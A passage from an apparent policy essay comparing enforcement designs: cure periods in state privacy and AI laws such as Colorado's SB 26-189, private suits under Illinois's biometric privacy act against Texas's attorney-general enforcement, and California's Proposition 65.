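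Formal enforcement increased after mandatory cure periods ended, at least in California. Bonta reached one CCPA settlement, with Sephora, in the two and a half years of mandatory cures. Lowenstein Sandler's *CCPA Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists six more by February 2026, including one for $1.4 million with the game maker Jam City. According to the firm, the focus of the cases also shifted from whether a company offered an opt-out to whether the opt-out worked. In Connecticut, the first settlement came six months after the cure period ended. Stoel Rives' *Oregon Privacy Compliance in 2026* reports that Oregon's staff now start investigations themselves, sometimes with automated scanning tools, but gives no number of cases.

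Each state also changed its privacy rules on the day its cure period ended. California's amended privacy act took effect on 1 January 2023. Connecticut began requiring websites to honour opt-out signals, and Oregon introduced the same requirement along with a ban on selling precise location data. The new duties created more ways to break the law, so some increase was likely even if the cure periods had stayed in place.

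Privacy offices also get better at building cases with experience and staff, and a case can take longer than a cure period. TicketNetwork, for example, settled after the expiry date over a notice from 2023. A count of settlements measures the office's work, while the argument against cure periods is about companies the office never contacts. If ending the cure period frightened those companies into complying, the number of cases might even fall.

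A better test would compare the conduct of a random sample of companies before and after their state's cure period ended, with companies in a state that kept its cure period as a control group. Data brokers would be convenient to start with because several states publish registers of them.

### Notices, links and uses of data

Most of the recorded fixes concern what companies tell people. Of the 27 example cases California published in 2021, Holland & Knight counted 18 about missing or inadequate disclosures, seven about opt-outs and two about contracts with service providers. None concerned whether a company had handed over all the data it should have when it answered a request for someone's data.

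In Connecticut, companies added the state's privacy rights to their notices, repaired request forms, used larger type and deleted statements that they might charge for requests. Some of these changes matter in practice, because a person cannot opt out through a broken link. But as with Europe's consent banners, companies may not respect people's opt-out choices in their databases.

Complaints in Oregon suggest that companies often do not fully comply with the state's privacy law. More than a year after the law took effect, many of the companies named in complaints still failed to provide a proper list of the third parties that had received people's data. Some told customers to download or delete their data through their own accounts, but those accounts did not show marketing profiles, shopping patterns and other records. A company could therefore have an excellent privacy notice and still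 keep the data its customers most wanted to find.

There are a few exceptions. After a Connecticut cure notice, a telehealth company changed how it asked for consent to use health data and carried out a risk assessment. In another case, a person who had just finished chemotherapy received an advertisement for cremation services. The Connecticut attorney general's office found that the mailing list had used only names, ages and postcodes, and the cremation company's cure was to explain its use of outside data in its privacy notice. The data analytics firm behind the list went further. After a broader investigation in which the office asked how the firm worked, it promised to leave all sensitive data about Connecticut residents out of future marketing campaigns.

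Connecticut's lawyers reached a similar view of their own tools when they began enforcing new rules on children's data in October 2024. They sent only two violation notices in the first year and relied mostly on demands for information, because the problems were complex and "not easily 'fixed'". Their staff tested apps on phones to see where the data went and found advertising software in a popular game, which they could not have learned from a privacy notice.

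### Cure periods in AI law

Texas was early to include a cure period in an AI law. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as building AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a company has 60 days after notice to cure a violation. The company must confirm the fix in writing, with supporting documents. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one.

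Colorado took longer to adopt the same device. In 2024 its legislature passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination, which required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to manage risks and assess impacts. Businesses objected to the cost, and the law never took effect. In 2026 xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block it, and the federal government intervened on the company's side. Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement, and on 27 April a federal court ordered a pause (Scace 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The order also barred the attorney general from opening investigations, and it covered any replacement law passed in the same session.

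The replacement, SB 26-189, passed the House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1. The bill's main sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, said in KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) that "everybody lost and everybody won." Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The new law applies to software that materially influences important decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending or health care. Companies must give notice before they use such software, explain its role within 30 days of a bad outcome, and offer a human review where commercially reasonable. The legislature dropped the duties to manage risk and assess impacts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. The remaining duties are mostly to give notices and explanations, and cure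 letters have the best record with duties of this kind.

Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's SB 26-189. Penalties run up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If the attorney general thinks a cure is possible, the company must get 60 days to fix the violation before the state starts any action, including a request for an immediate court order. The attorney general can skip the cure period if he or she can show that the violation was knowing or repeated. The cure requirement expires on 1 January 2030. During the three years before then, a company that waits for a notice before complying is unlikely to be penalized for waiting.

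### What cure periods are good for

A small company with no lawyer on staff may break a privacy law without knowing the law exists. A letter from the regulator can inform the company at little cost, without punishing it for not knowing. Tong's office found that some companies corrected more than it had asked them to. One believed it was too small for the law to apply but updated its privacy notice anyway because it hoped to grow.

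New laws are also unclear. Under SB 26-189, software "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, and the attorney general may define the phrase further. The Colorado Attorney General filed draft rules to clarify the law in August 2026, less than five months before it was due to take effect. A reasonable lawyer could interpret "trivial" too broadly, and a penalty of $20,000 per applicant seems harsh for a company that makes the same mistake.

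Letters that take little staff time help a short-staffed office most when it can find nearly all the violators. Oregon's staff used state registers to list data brokers, read their privacy notices and wrote to the brokers that had not mentioned the new law. A broker on that list could save little by waiting, because its chance of getting a letter was close to 1. In the earlier example, raising that chance from 0.1 to 0.95 reduces the expected saving from $1.8 million to $100,000.

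This works for documents that anyone can read online. Outsiders usually cannot see whether a company uses hiring software, as New York City's experience showed, so the chance of a notice may be far below one in ten. A guaranteed cure period therefore does more damage when violations are harder to see.

Most of these benefits do not require a guaranteed cure period. If warning letters are optional, an attorney general can still send them to businesses that misunderstood the law, and can sue a company that clearly put off complying until it was caught. Connecticut and Oregon moved to that arrangement after eighteen months. A guarantee also protects companies from an attorney general who would rather sue for publicity than send a warning. Small companies may value that protection, but a legislature could limit it to them.

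### Violations that 60 days cannot undo

Suppose an employer in Colorado uses covered software to reject 1,960 of 2,000 applicants and sends none of them the required explanation. If a court counted each missing explanation as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $39.2 million. The attorney general finds out eight months later and sends a notice. Within 60 days, the employer posts the missing disclosures, mails the 1,960 explanations and offers human reviews, but the 40 jobs were filled long before.

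Whether the employer has cured the violation depends on what "cure" means. Companies can cure almost anything if it means following the law from now on, but very little beyond a late filing if it means restoring the people affected to where they would have been. Companies will presumably argue for the first meaning. SB 26-189 lets the attorney general decide whether a cure is possible, so he could sue this employer at once without giving it a chance to cure.

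Violations involving AI models raise the same difficulty in a sharper form:

| Violation | What the developer could do in 60 days | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| It failed to publish a required safety document | Publish it | Little, unless someone needed the document earlier |
| It made a false claim about a model's safety | Correct the claim | Decisions that customers made in reliance on it |
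| It skipped a safety test before release | Run the test and withdraw the model if it fails | The risk to the public in the meantime, and any copies of the weights that people downloaded |
| It failed to protect the weights and someone stole them | Improve its security | The theft |
| Its model helped a user plan an attack | Block similar requests | The help already given |

The skipped test is the hardest of these to classify. If the model passes the late test, the developer can say that nobody was harmed and the violation was a formality. But it risked other people's safety when it released the model, and a cure period would let it keep what it gained by skipping the test. If the model fails, a developer that runs it on its own servers can withdraw it within hours, while one that published the weights can only ask people to delete them.

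A legislature could specify in the law which violations can be cured instead of leaving that to the enforcer. It could allow a cure only for missing or defective documents, and not for a skipped test, a false statement or a release without promised safeguards. Texas's higher penalties for incurable violations are a step in this direction, but a court decides which violations are incurable only after they occur, so a developer choosing whether to run a test doesn't know beforehand whether skipping it would be curable.

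## The Illinois biometric privacy law and its Texas counterpart

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 leaves enforcement to the people whose data companies collect. An employer that scans workers' fingerprints without their written consent gets no warning letter and no time to fix the violation before it can be sued. It may first learn of the violation from a class action, a lawsuit that one person brings on behalf of everyone in the same position. Texas has a similar law that only the attorney general can enforce, so the two states offer a rare comparison of different enforcement designs for nearly the same duties.

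### Similar duties, different enforcers

Both laws cover fingerprints, voiceprints, retina or iris scans, and records of hand or face geometry. Illinois legislators worried that a person can change a stolen Social Security number but not a stolen fingerprint.

Under BIPA, a company must first tell a person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. Texas requires notice and consent but does not insist on writing, and companies must destroy the data within a year of no longer needing it. The penalties, set out in the Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/20* and the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, differ much more:

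| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Any person "aggrieved" by a violation | Only the attorney general |
| Price of a violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or the actual loss if that is higher | Up to $25,000 |
| Who receives the money | The people who sue, plus their lawyers' fees | The state |

Since January 2026 the Texas law has also exempted the training of AI systems, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific person. Biometric Update's *Illinois business community fighting for further reform of biometrics regulation* reports that Illinois business groups want more relief from BIPA and argue that it deters AI development in the state.

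### A thumbprint at an amusement park

In 2014, 14-year-old Alexander Rosenbach went on a school trip to the Six Flags amusement park in Gurnee, Illinois, where he had to scan his thumb to collect his season pass. His mother asked for the paperwork when he got home, and he told her there wasn't any. She sued on behalf of him and other pass holders, and Six Flags replied that he had suffered no injury.

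The Illinois Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defence in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corporation* (2019). It reasoned that the legislature had given people the right to refuse a scan, and that a company took that right away by scanning them without asking, so they could sue without showing any further loss. The judges also argued that complying costs little, that the leak of a fingerprint can't be undone, and that a company has "the strongest possible incentive" to obey if it faces liability before anyone gets hurt.

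If Six Flags had sold passes to 50,000 people in the same way, their $1,000 claims would total at least $50 million, and the same evidence would prove nearly all of them. An enforcer with no technical capacity can win such a case by requesting the signed releases and showing that the company doesn't have them.

Maatman and Riley's *DMCAR Trend #4*, a review by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies, reports that plaintiffs filed only about two suits a year under the Illinois law from 2008 to 2016. Legal Newsline, using the same firm's data, reports fewer than 60 suits in 2017 and more than 300 in 2019. Other counts are lower but also jump after *Rosenbach*. A private right of action evidently has little effect until lawyers believe they can win suits under it.

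### Paying by the scan

Latrina Cothron managed a White Castle restaurant, where staff scanned their fingerprints to see their pay stubs and use the computers. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled 4–3 in *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc.* (2023) that every scan without consent was a separate violation. White Castle estimated that it could owe 9,500 current and former workers more than $17 billion, or about $1.8 million each.

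The dissenting judges thought a worker loses control of her fingerprint when the company first obtains it and loses nothing more from later scans. This is the more natural account of the harm. The majority relied mainly on the wording of the act, but it also quoted a federal court's point that if only the first scan counts, a company that has already broken the law has little reason to stop.

An invented warehouse shows how much depended on the question. It has 200 workers, who scan in and out of 250 shifts a year. Two weeks before *Cothron*, the same court had given plaintiffs five years to sue, so the scans at issue number

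200 × 2 × 250 × 5 = 500,000

| | If negligent | If reckless |
|---|---|---|
| Per scan, after *Cothron* | $500 million | $2.5 billion |
| Per person, after the 2024 amendment | $200,000 | $1 million |

If the time clock also sends each scan to an outside vendor without consent, as White Castle's system allegedly did, that is a second kind of violation and could double every figure.

A judge was unlikely to order a warehouse to pay $500 million. The majority in *Cothron* said that damages were discretionary and that nothing in the act suggested the legislature wanted to destroy businesses. A federal judge cited that language in June 2023 when he threw out a $228 million award and ordered a new trial, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Supreme Court Declines to Reconsider Privacy Act Per Scan Damages*. But a company deciding whether to settle has to guess how much its judge would award, and even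 a small chance of a ruinous award can justify a large settlement.

The majority asked the legislature to clarify what it wanted. In August 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same method and let people sign the release electronically (Benesch, *Illinois Amends Biometric Information Privacy Act to Reign in Liquidated Damages*, 2024). In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the limit to cases already pending when it passed (Illinois State Bar Association, *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, 2026).

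Maatman and Riley count 427 suits in 2024 and 150 in 2025, a fall of 65 per cent, and think plaintiffs' firms moved on to statutes that pay better. One is a 1967 California wiretapping law, which offers $5,000 per violation and which lawyers now use against tracking software on websites. The amendment may not explain the whole drop, because filings in federal court were already falling before it. Biometric Update's *BIPA filings in federal court down* reported 13 in the first quarter of 2024, down from more than two dozen a year earlier.

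On rough assumptions, the smaller penalty still gives the warehouse a reason to comply, but only barely. Suppose it costs the warehouse $2,000 to write a notice and collect 200 signatures. With $200,000 at stake, that is worth doing if the chance of a suit is above 1 per cent. Chamber of Progress' *Trial lawyers win, consumers & local businesses lose, law threatens helpful tech* found that 88 per cent of suits concern employment. Nobody knows how many Illinois employers use biometric clocks, but if there are 10,000 and the 88 per cent figure is right, the yearly chance of a suit was about 3.8 per cent in 2024 and 1.3 per cent in 2025. The 2025 chance would be too low to justify the expense if the company expected to settle for half. Larger employers have more to lose and are more attractive to sue.

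The amendment also brought back the problem the majority had worried about. Once the warehouse has scanned all 200 workers illegally, scanning them again tomorrow doesn't increase the damages it owes, unless a judge orders it to stop or finds that continuing was reckless. Setting damages at a fixed sum per worker per year would have avoided awards in the billions while still penalizing continued violations.

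### What companies changed

Most of the suits were about time clocks. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, employers had often used the clocks for years without getting written consent, perhaps unaware that they needed it. They responded to the suits mostly with paperwork. One manufacturers' association gave its members a compliance form (TMA's *What is BIPA and how best to comply with the law?*). According to Cothron's complaint, White Castle first asked for her consent in 2018, ten years after the law took effect and about a year after suits began to multiply. The timing suggests that employers responded to the lawsuits rather than the statute, though a date from one company is weak evidence.

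BIPA was partly meant to produce consent forms, which tell workers something they may not have known. The forms give workers less choice than they appear to, because the act lets employers make signing a release a condition of employment, so a worker who refuses may have to find another job. Nor does a signed form change how the time clock works. BIPA's duty to destroy old data probably does more to reduce the risk of a leak, but a plaintiff can prove that a form is missing much more easily than she can prove that a company still has a former employee's fingerprints.

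Facebook made a larger change. In 2021 a judge approved a $650 million settlement with its Illinois users over face recognition in their photographs (Associated Press' *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas in privacy lawsuit* (2024)). Later that year Facebook shut the system down and deleted the face data of more than a billion people, according to *Texas AG wins $1.4B settlement from Facebook-parent Meta over facial-capture charges* (2024), a news report on the blog The Last Chance of Freedom. Deleting the data removed the risk that it would be stolen, which asking users for consent would not have done. The Illinois suit very likely contributed, because Facebook had just learned how much a suit by one state's users could cost. But the company was also under pressure from regulators and the press around the world, and its announcement cited public concern about the technology and the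 lack of clear rules. It could have satisfied BIPA by asking Illinois users for consent, so the law alone doesn't explain why Facebook shut the system down worldwide.

BIPA's clearest success may be a case against Clearview AI, which collected billions of photographs from the web so that customers could identify a stranger from a picture. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under BIPA in 2020. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed to stop offering its database to most private companies and individuals across the United States, and to sell to no one in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Clearview could not have fixed the violation with a consent form, because it had no contact with the people in its photographs. The settlement restricted who could use the database but did not require Clearview to dismantle it, and police forces in other states could still search it.

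Google's Nest cameras can learn to recognise familiar faces and adjust their alerts, but Google doesn't offer this feature to Illinois residents, according to WJBC, a local radio station. It is hard to doubt the law's influence, because Google withheld the feature in the state with the law. A doorbell camera scans people such as the postman and the neighbours' children, so withholding the feature protects people whose signed consent Google could not easily have obtained, but it also deprives households that would have liked it. ITIF's *Updates to Illinois Biometric Privacy Law Too Small a Step* (2024), a statement from a technology policy think tank, says that some companies have left Illinois entirely.

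These cases are all famous anecdotes. Researchers have counted BIPA suits and payouts, but those figures don't show how many employers now get consent, delete old fingerprints or use plastic badges again. Someone could find out fairly cheaply by surveying branches of the same chains on both sides of the Illinois–Indiana border.

### Texas waits thirteen years

The Texas law took effect in April 2009. Facebook began suggesting names for faces in photographs in 2011 and, by the state's account, ran face recognition for more than a decade on virtually every face that users uploaded. Attorney General Ken Paxton sued in February 2022. The Texas Attorney General describes this as the first suit under the law.

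By then Facebook had already closed the system, so the suit could not have caused the closure. Meta, Facebook's parent company, agreed to settle just over a week before the trial was due and will pay $1.4 billion over five years, according to Torralva (2024) in *Texas Obtains $1.4B Settlement From Meta over Facial Recognition Data*. The attorney general's office nevertheless presented the settlement as a way to stop Meta's practice.

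Google then agreed to pay $1.375 billion in a settlement that Texas finalised on 31 October 2025 (Broadband Breakfast's *Texas Finalizes $1.3B Privacy Settlement With Google* (2025)). The settlement resolved two lawsuits that also covered location tracking and browsing data, so it is unclear how much of the money was for biometrics. Google said that the claims concerned policies it had changed long before, and that the preliminary settlement did not require it to change any product (The Texas Tribune's *Ken Paxton says Google will pay Texas $1.4 billion to settle* (2025)). Texas has collected far larger sums than Illinois plaintiffs usually do, but no change in either company's practices has been documented.

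Meta settled claims over the same violation in both states, for roughly $50 per resident in Illinois and $45 per resident in Texas. Against a company that size, a single public case in Texas recovered about as much per resident as the private case in Illinois, though about three years later. Texas also shows that a public enforcer can bring in outside lawyers when it lacks capacity, since two private law firms, Keller Postman and McKool Smith, worked on the Meta case as the state's co-counsel.

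The comparison is very different for an ordinary employer. If Texas counted one violation per worker, the warehouse with 200 workers would face up to $5 million, or 25 times the Illinois figure for negligence. Texas could therefore deter it equally with far fewer cases. At the 2025 rate of suits, the Illinois warehouse's expected penalty is about $2,600 a year (1.3 per cent of $200,000). Texas could match that by suing about one such employer in 1,900 each year, or five out of 10,000. But it brought no cases for almost thirteen years, and its first two were against technology giants, so a warehouse owner in Houston could reasonably conclude that the attorney general was unlikely to sue her over a time clock.

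Companies the state never contacts may still learn about a big case from their lawyers. In November 2022, Huffman and Treas (2022), of the law firm Holland & Knight, warned clients that a single capture might count as several violations of the Texas law, at $25,000 each, and that the law could protect bystanders in photographs. It is unknown whether many companies act on such warnings. In 2023 a Texas legislator proposed letting affected individuals sue for the same penalty, but under the current law only the attorney general can do so.

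### The argument over private suits

BIPA's critics cite it as a reason to keep private suits out of AI law. In their Progressive Policy Institute paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, Goldberg and Hansen call it "the poster child" for lawsuits without injury. Both work at Shook, Hardy & Bacon, a law firm that defends companies, so they know this litigation well and are on the defendants' side. They want legislatures to let only government lawyers enforce new AI rules, and to leave private suits under existing law to people who have suffered actual harm, such as victims of discrimination or fraud.

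They complain in part that courts changed the deal legislators had made, because legislators understood "aggrieved" to mean harmed. The judges in *Rosenbach* reasonably answered that Illinois courts had since at least 1913 used the word for anyone whose legal right was invaded, and that when the legislature wanted to require proof of actual damage, as in its consumer fraud act, it had said so.

The figures they cite on lawyers' earnings can mislead. They come from a study by Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, which found that individuals received an average of $506 and law firms $11.5 million. The study drew those averages from eight settlements with consumers, although most BIPA suits are about employment. It also compared a firm's whole fee with one person's share. If 100,000 people each received $506, the firm's $11.5 million would be less than a fifth of the combined payout.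 That may still be too much for asking a company for its consent forms, but the size of the fee does not show that the suits failed to deter anyone.

Goldberg and Hansen argue more convincingly that a defendant expecting years of litigation and a small chance of a ruinous verdict may settle even if it did nothing wrong. A penalty that falls on innocent and guilty companies alike gives neither much reason to comply. This problem was probably worst under per-scan damages, and the 2024 amendment reduced it.

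They also argue that assigning fault for AI violations requires judgment. When a model produces a discriminatory insurance contract, the developer, the deployer or a user may be at fault. An attorney general can investigate before deciding whom to punish, if anyone, whereas private lawyers, they say, sue first. Under BIPA, by contrast, fault is usually obvious once someone asks for the release. If private plaintiffs could enforce a frontier AI law, they would probably start with missing pages in safety frameworks, because those violations are the cheapest to prove.

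Scholars who defend private enforcement reply that lawsuits also uncover information. Lauren Henry Scholz argues in *Private Rights of Action in Privacy Law* (2022) that private suits draw on knowledge regulators lack and force companies to hand over evidence. A plaintiffs' firm with a large claim at stake can afford experts that a state office cannot. But plaintiffs can struggle to get far enough in a lawsuit to demand the evidence. White Castle's workers all knew they had scanned their fingers, whereas job applicants in New York City seldom know that software rejected them.

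Federal courts require a plaintiff to show concrete harm, though state courts can be more generous, as Illinois shows. Goldberg and Hansen quote the Supreme Court's example of a woman who gets home safely after a reckless driver swerves near her. The Court says she has cause to celebrate, not to sue. Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove argue in *Privacy Harms* (2022) that requiring proof of harm makes sense when a suit is meant to compensate someone, but not when it is meant to deter. The driver should still be punished, and the Court's example assumes that the police can stop him. The case for private suits is strongest where no public official is enforcing the law, as in Texas before 2022.

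Goldberg and Hansen think government enforcement has a good record and cite California's 75 per cent response to cure notices, but that figure is weak evidence about companies that never received a notice. They would also give a company that complies with an AI law complete protection from penalties. Unless someone checks what the company does, this protection would reward the paperwork that Edelman warned about.

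Legislatures have tried to find a middle course. In 2024, Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill with a private right of action that would have run from 2027 to 2029 and covered only data brokers and companies with data on at least 100,000 residents. The governor vetoed the bill, citing fear among small businesses, most of which it would have exempted. Another option is to let private plaintiffs seek a court order and their legal costs but no statutory damages. The Clearview suit sought only an order, and it changed more than most of the suits over time clocks did. But without damages there would be far fewer suits, because they would depend on nonprofits with limited budgets, and an employer with a fingerprint clock would have little more to fear than it does in Texas.

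## California's Proposition 65

Under Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, a company that exposes people to a listed chemical without warning them must show that the dose is low enough to need no warning. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove that a handbag, for example, gives its owner a dangerous dose of lead. That would be much harder than proving a biometric privacy violation by an Illinois employer, which a plaintiff can do by asking for the worker's signed release.

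### From a list to a lawsuit

The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), a state science agency, keeps a list of chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. It adds many of them because another official body has already identified the danger. The list had 879 entries in August 2026, according to *Establishing Proposition 65 Safe Harbor Levels for Estragole and Methyleugenol in Cosmetics*.

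Starting a year after OEHHA lists a chemical, any business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly exposes someone to it. Exposures below a set threshold need no warning. For a carcinogen, the threshold is the dose that would cause one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for life, and for a chemical that harms reproduction, it is one thousandth of the dose that has no observable effect (Polsky and Schwarzman 2020, *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*).

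Public prosecutors can enforce the law, and so can anyone else. A private enforcer sends the company a notice and waits 60 days. If no prosecutor has taken up the case by then, she can sue, even if she never bought the product. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, and the attorney general argues that each exposure without a warning can count as one. A successful private enforcer can recover her lawyers' fees and keeps a quarter of the penalty. The rest goes to OEHHA. By 2017 private parties had sent more than 22,000 notices, and the law had produced more than 5,000 suits.

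### Who has to prove what

The plaintiff has to show that the product exposes people to a listed chemical, and the burden of proof then moves to the company. CalChamber's *Proposition 65* (2025), a position paper from California's main business lobby, argues that this abandons the principle of "innocent until proven guilty". Although that principle belongs to criminal law and Proposition 65 suits are civil, the complaint has some force because a company may have to pay a toxicologist to show that a trace of lead it never knowingly added is harmless.

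When nobody has done the research, the side with the burden of proof loses. That is usually the plaintiff, so a company can protect itself by not studying its own product. Proposition 65 puts the burden on the company, so an enforcer with no toxicologists on staff can bring a case with a laboratory result showing that the product contains the chemical.

The rule also gives companies a reason to want the state to set clear limits. OEHHA publishes "safe harbor levels", daily doses below which a company doesn't have to give a warning, and had set more than 300 by 2020. If a chemical has no such level, each side hires experts to argue about the right number. OEHHA's new director, Kristina Thayer, hopes to increase the agency's capacity to develop these levels (DeMuro, 2025, *What does California's new OEHHA director envision for Prop 65*).

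### One handbag, several ways to comply

All the figures in this example are invented. An importer sells 100,000 imitation-leather handbags a year, 20,000 of them in California, and earns $10 on each. The pigment in the bags contains lead. If 500 micrograms of lead a day has no observable effect on reproduction, the threshold is 0.5 micrograms a day.

| Choice | Cost in the first year | Where the cost comes from |
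|---|---|---|
| Put a warning on the Californian bags | $32,000 | $2,000 for labels, plus 3,000 lost sales if 15 per cent of buyers put the bag back |
| Change the pigment in the Californian bags | $24,000 | 20 cents a bag, plus $20,000 for a separate production run |
| Change the pigment in every bag | $20,000 | 20 cents a bag |
| Test the bag and rely on the result | $40,000 | A study of how much lead rubs off on hands and reaches the mouth |

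Testing handbags is expensive because the threshold applies to the dose of lead a person takes in. A laboratory can measure the lead in a scrap of material for perhaps $50, but that doesn't show how much the owner swallows. In this case, changing every bag is the cheapest choice, so a California law can also change the handbags sold in Ohio.

The importer could also do nothing. If a suit would cost $80,000 to settle, and the importer would then have to spend $20,000 changing the pigment anyway, the expected cost of waiting is $100,000 times the chance of a suit. Changing the pigment now is cheaper if that chance is above 20 per cent. If plaintiffs had to pay for the $40,000 study themselves, fewer would sue, and the importer might reasonably take the risk.

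The answer also depends on how many shoppers the warning deters. If only 2 per cent put the bag back, the warning costs the importer $6,000 a year, and the importer leaves the lead in the bag.

### What blood and urine samples show

*Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) examines whether Proposition 65 affected the levels of 37 chemicals in people's bodies from 1999 to 2016. The data come from a national health survey that takes blood and urine samples from people in 15 places each year.

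| When California listed the chemical | Chemicals | Levels fell nationwide |
|---|---|---|
| Before the survey data began | 11 | 8 |
| During the survey period | 11 | 6 |
| Later or never | 15 | 11 |

For the 11 chemicals listed during the survey, the researchers could compare levels before and after listing. They measured how much each chemical's level changed in Californians and subtracted the change in everyone else, a method called difference-in-differences. If the law had worked only in California, levels should have fallen further there. The difference was not statistically significant for any of the 11.

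This result could mean that companies changed their products nationwide, in which case people in other states benefited too and are a poor comparison group. But a law with no effect would have produced the same result. The fall in unlisted chemicals makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that the law had no effect, although other regulators, lawsuits and consumer campaigns were targeting many of those chemicals.

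The timing of changes in particular chemicals is better evidence. California listed DEHP, a plastic softener, for reproductive harm in 2003. Its levels then fell while those of DiNP, a close substitute, rose. General worry about plastics would not obviously have moved the two in opposite directions. California listed DiNP in 2013, and its median level fell by 65 per cent between the 2013–14 and 2015–16 surveys. However, legislators elsewhere were also restricting this family of chemicals, and the DiNP figure is based on a single survey round after the listing.

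Knox and her colleagues wrote that they found it difficult to attribute the changes to Proposition 65. Knox made a stronger claim in a press release from her employer, Silent Spring Institute, *People's exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* (2024), describing the national decline as "driven in part by Proposition 65". Some of the study's funding came from payments that private enforcers had directed to the institute when settling Proposition 65 cases. The published paper nonetheless includes results that don't help the law's supporters. For example, Californians had lower levels than other Americans of 18 of the 37 chemicals, but this was about as common for unlisted chemicals as for listed ones.

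Factory emissions avoid the problem of the comparison group, because cutting emissions at a factory in California doesn't cut them in other states. Polsky and Schwarzman describe an analysis by the Environmental Defense Fund, published by David Roe, the law's main author. It compared California with the whole country from 1986 to 1996. Emissions of chemicals on the Proposition 65 list fell considerably more in California than nationally, but emissions of other reported chemicals did not. The analysis is probably the best comparative evidence of the law's effect, but it isn't the "proof positive" of deterrence that Polsky and Schwarzman call it, because other Californian air rules may have targeted the same chemicals.

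### What manufacturers say

For a study with Polsky and Schwarzman, Jennifer Ohayon conducted 32 interviews with business leaders at major manufacturers and retailers. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) summarises the answers. Of those interviewed, 78 per cent said Proposition 65 had prompted businesses to reformulate products. Among manufacturers, 81 per cent used its list to decide which chemicals to avoid, and 63 per cent said the law also led them to reformulate products sold outside California.

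Companies removed or reduced listed chemicals mainly because they hated the idea of a cancer label on their products, but also to avoid lawsuits. They were unsure how to convert a daily dose into a concentration in a product, so 41 per cent of interviewees removed a listed chemical instead of reducing it to the safe level, according to Food Packaging Forum's *California's Proposition 65 influences industry decision-making, research shows*. Many also asked suppliers for ingredient lists, and several dropped suppliers that would not change their formulas.

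The companies interviewed were large and were describing their own good behaviour. Scientific American's *California Told Companies to Label Toxic Chemicals. Instead They're Quietly Dropping Them* notes that they included leading "green" cleaning brands, which had other reasons to avoid toxic ingredients. A small importer that relies on not being noticed is unlikely to volunteer for an interview. Interviews can explain why a company reformulated, but they can't establish how many companies did or how much safer the products became.

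### Listing and lawsuits

California listed lead in 1987, and enforcers sued over different products many years later, so lead can help separate the effect of listing a chemical from the effect of suing over it. The Center for Environmental Health, a nonprofit that brings many Proposition 65 cases, measured what happened to two of those products.

| Product | Before the suits | After the suits |
|---|---|---|
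| Chilli and tamarind candies with hazardous lead levels | 45 per cent (2004) | 3 per cent (2009) |
| Imitation-leather purses with lead pigment | 34 per cent (2009) | 8 per cent (2016) |

Center for Environmental Health's *Lead in Candies and Purses Dropped Thanks to Prop 65 Litigation* credits Proposition 65 lawsuits with reducing lead in both products. Seventeen years of listing lead under the law had evidently not been enough to get it out of candy. But California also passed a separate law on lead in candy in 2005, and the federal food regulator lowered its recommended limit the next year, so the effect of the suits is easier to isolate for purses. Chemical Watch's *NGO study* (2019) reports that products bought online suggested a nationwide decline. The Center was a plaintiff in both cases and may have chosen to study its successes. Its study also had no comparison group of products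 that nobody had sued over.

Lawsuits have changed how businesses operate as well as the ingredients they use. Polsky and Schwarzman describe settlements in which grocery distribution centres agreed to limit truck idling and buy cleaner vehicles, and port operators in Los Angeles and Long Beach agreed to electrify cranes and yard tractors. Michael Freund, a lawyer who brought many of the air pollution cases, told Scientific American that every company he sued had a permit for its emissions. The suits therefore reduced pollution that other regulators had allowed.

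Listing a chemical can itself change what companies and regulators do. Some manufacturers told Ohayon that they try to anticipate new listings and change their formulas early. Polsky and Schwarzman found in legislative and regulatory records that other agencies also use the list, which spares them years of argument about which chemicals are dangerous. They trace restrictions on phthalates in toys and lead in wheel weights partly to Proposition 65. They acknowledge that their article is deliberately one-sided, and Polsky used to litigate Proposition 65 cases for the state.

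Still, much of a listing's force comes from the threat of a lawsuit. The purse figures suggest that companies selling cheap goods may not act until they are sued, while the interviews suggest that large brands act sooner.

### Warnings on everything

A company that fails to give a required warning can face a large penalty, but one that gives an unnecessary warning usually faces none. A company that is unsure whether the dose requires a warning is therefore safer printing one. The law firm Steptoe, which defends companies in these cases, argues that many businesses do this and that Californians no longer notice the warnings.

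Polsky and Schwarzman reply that only a small fraction of products on a supermarket shelf carry a warning. They also quote Edward Weil, a former public enforcer, who thought that people ignore a generic sign on an office building but notice a warning about lead in children's jewellery. Both sides may be right about different warnings. Whether people read the warnings matters even if the law is really aimed at manufacturers because, as the handbag example shows, adding a label that nobody reads is cheaper than switching to a new pigment.

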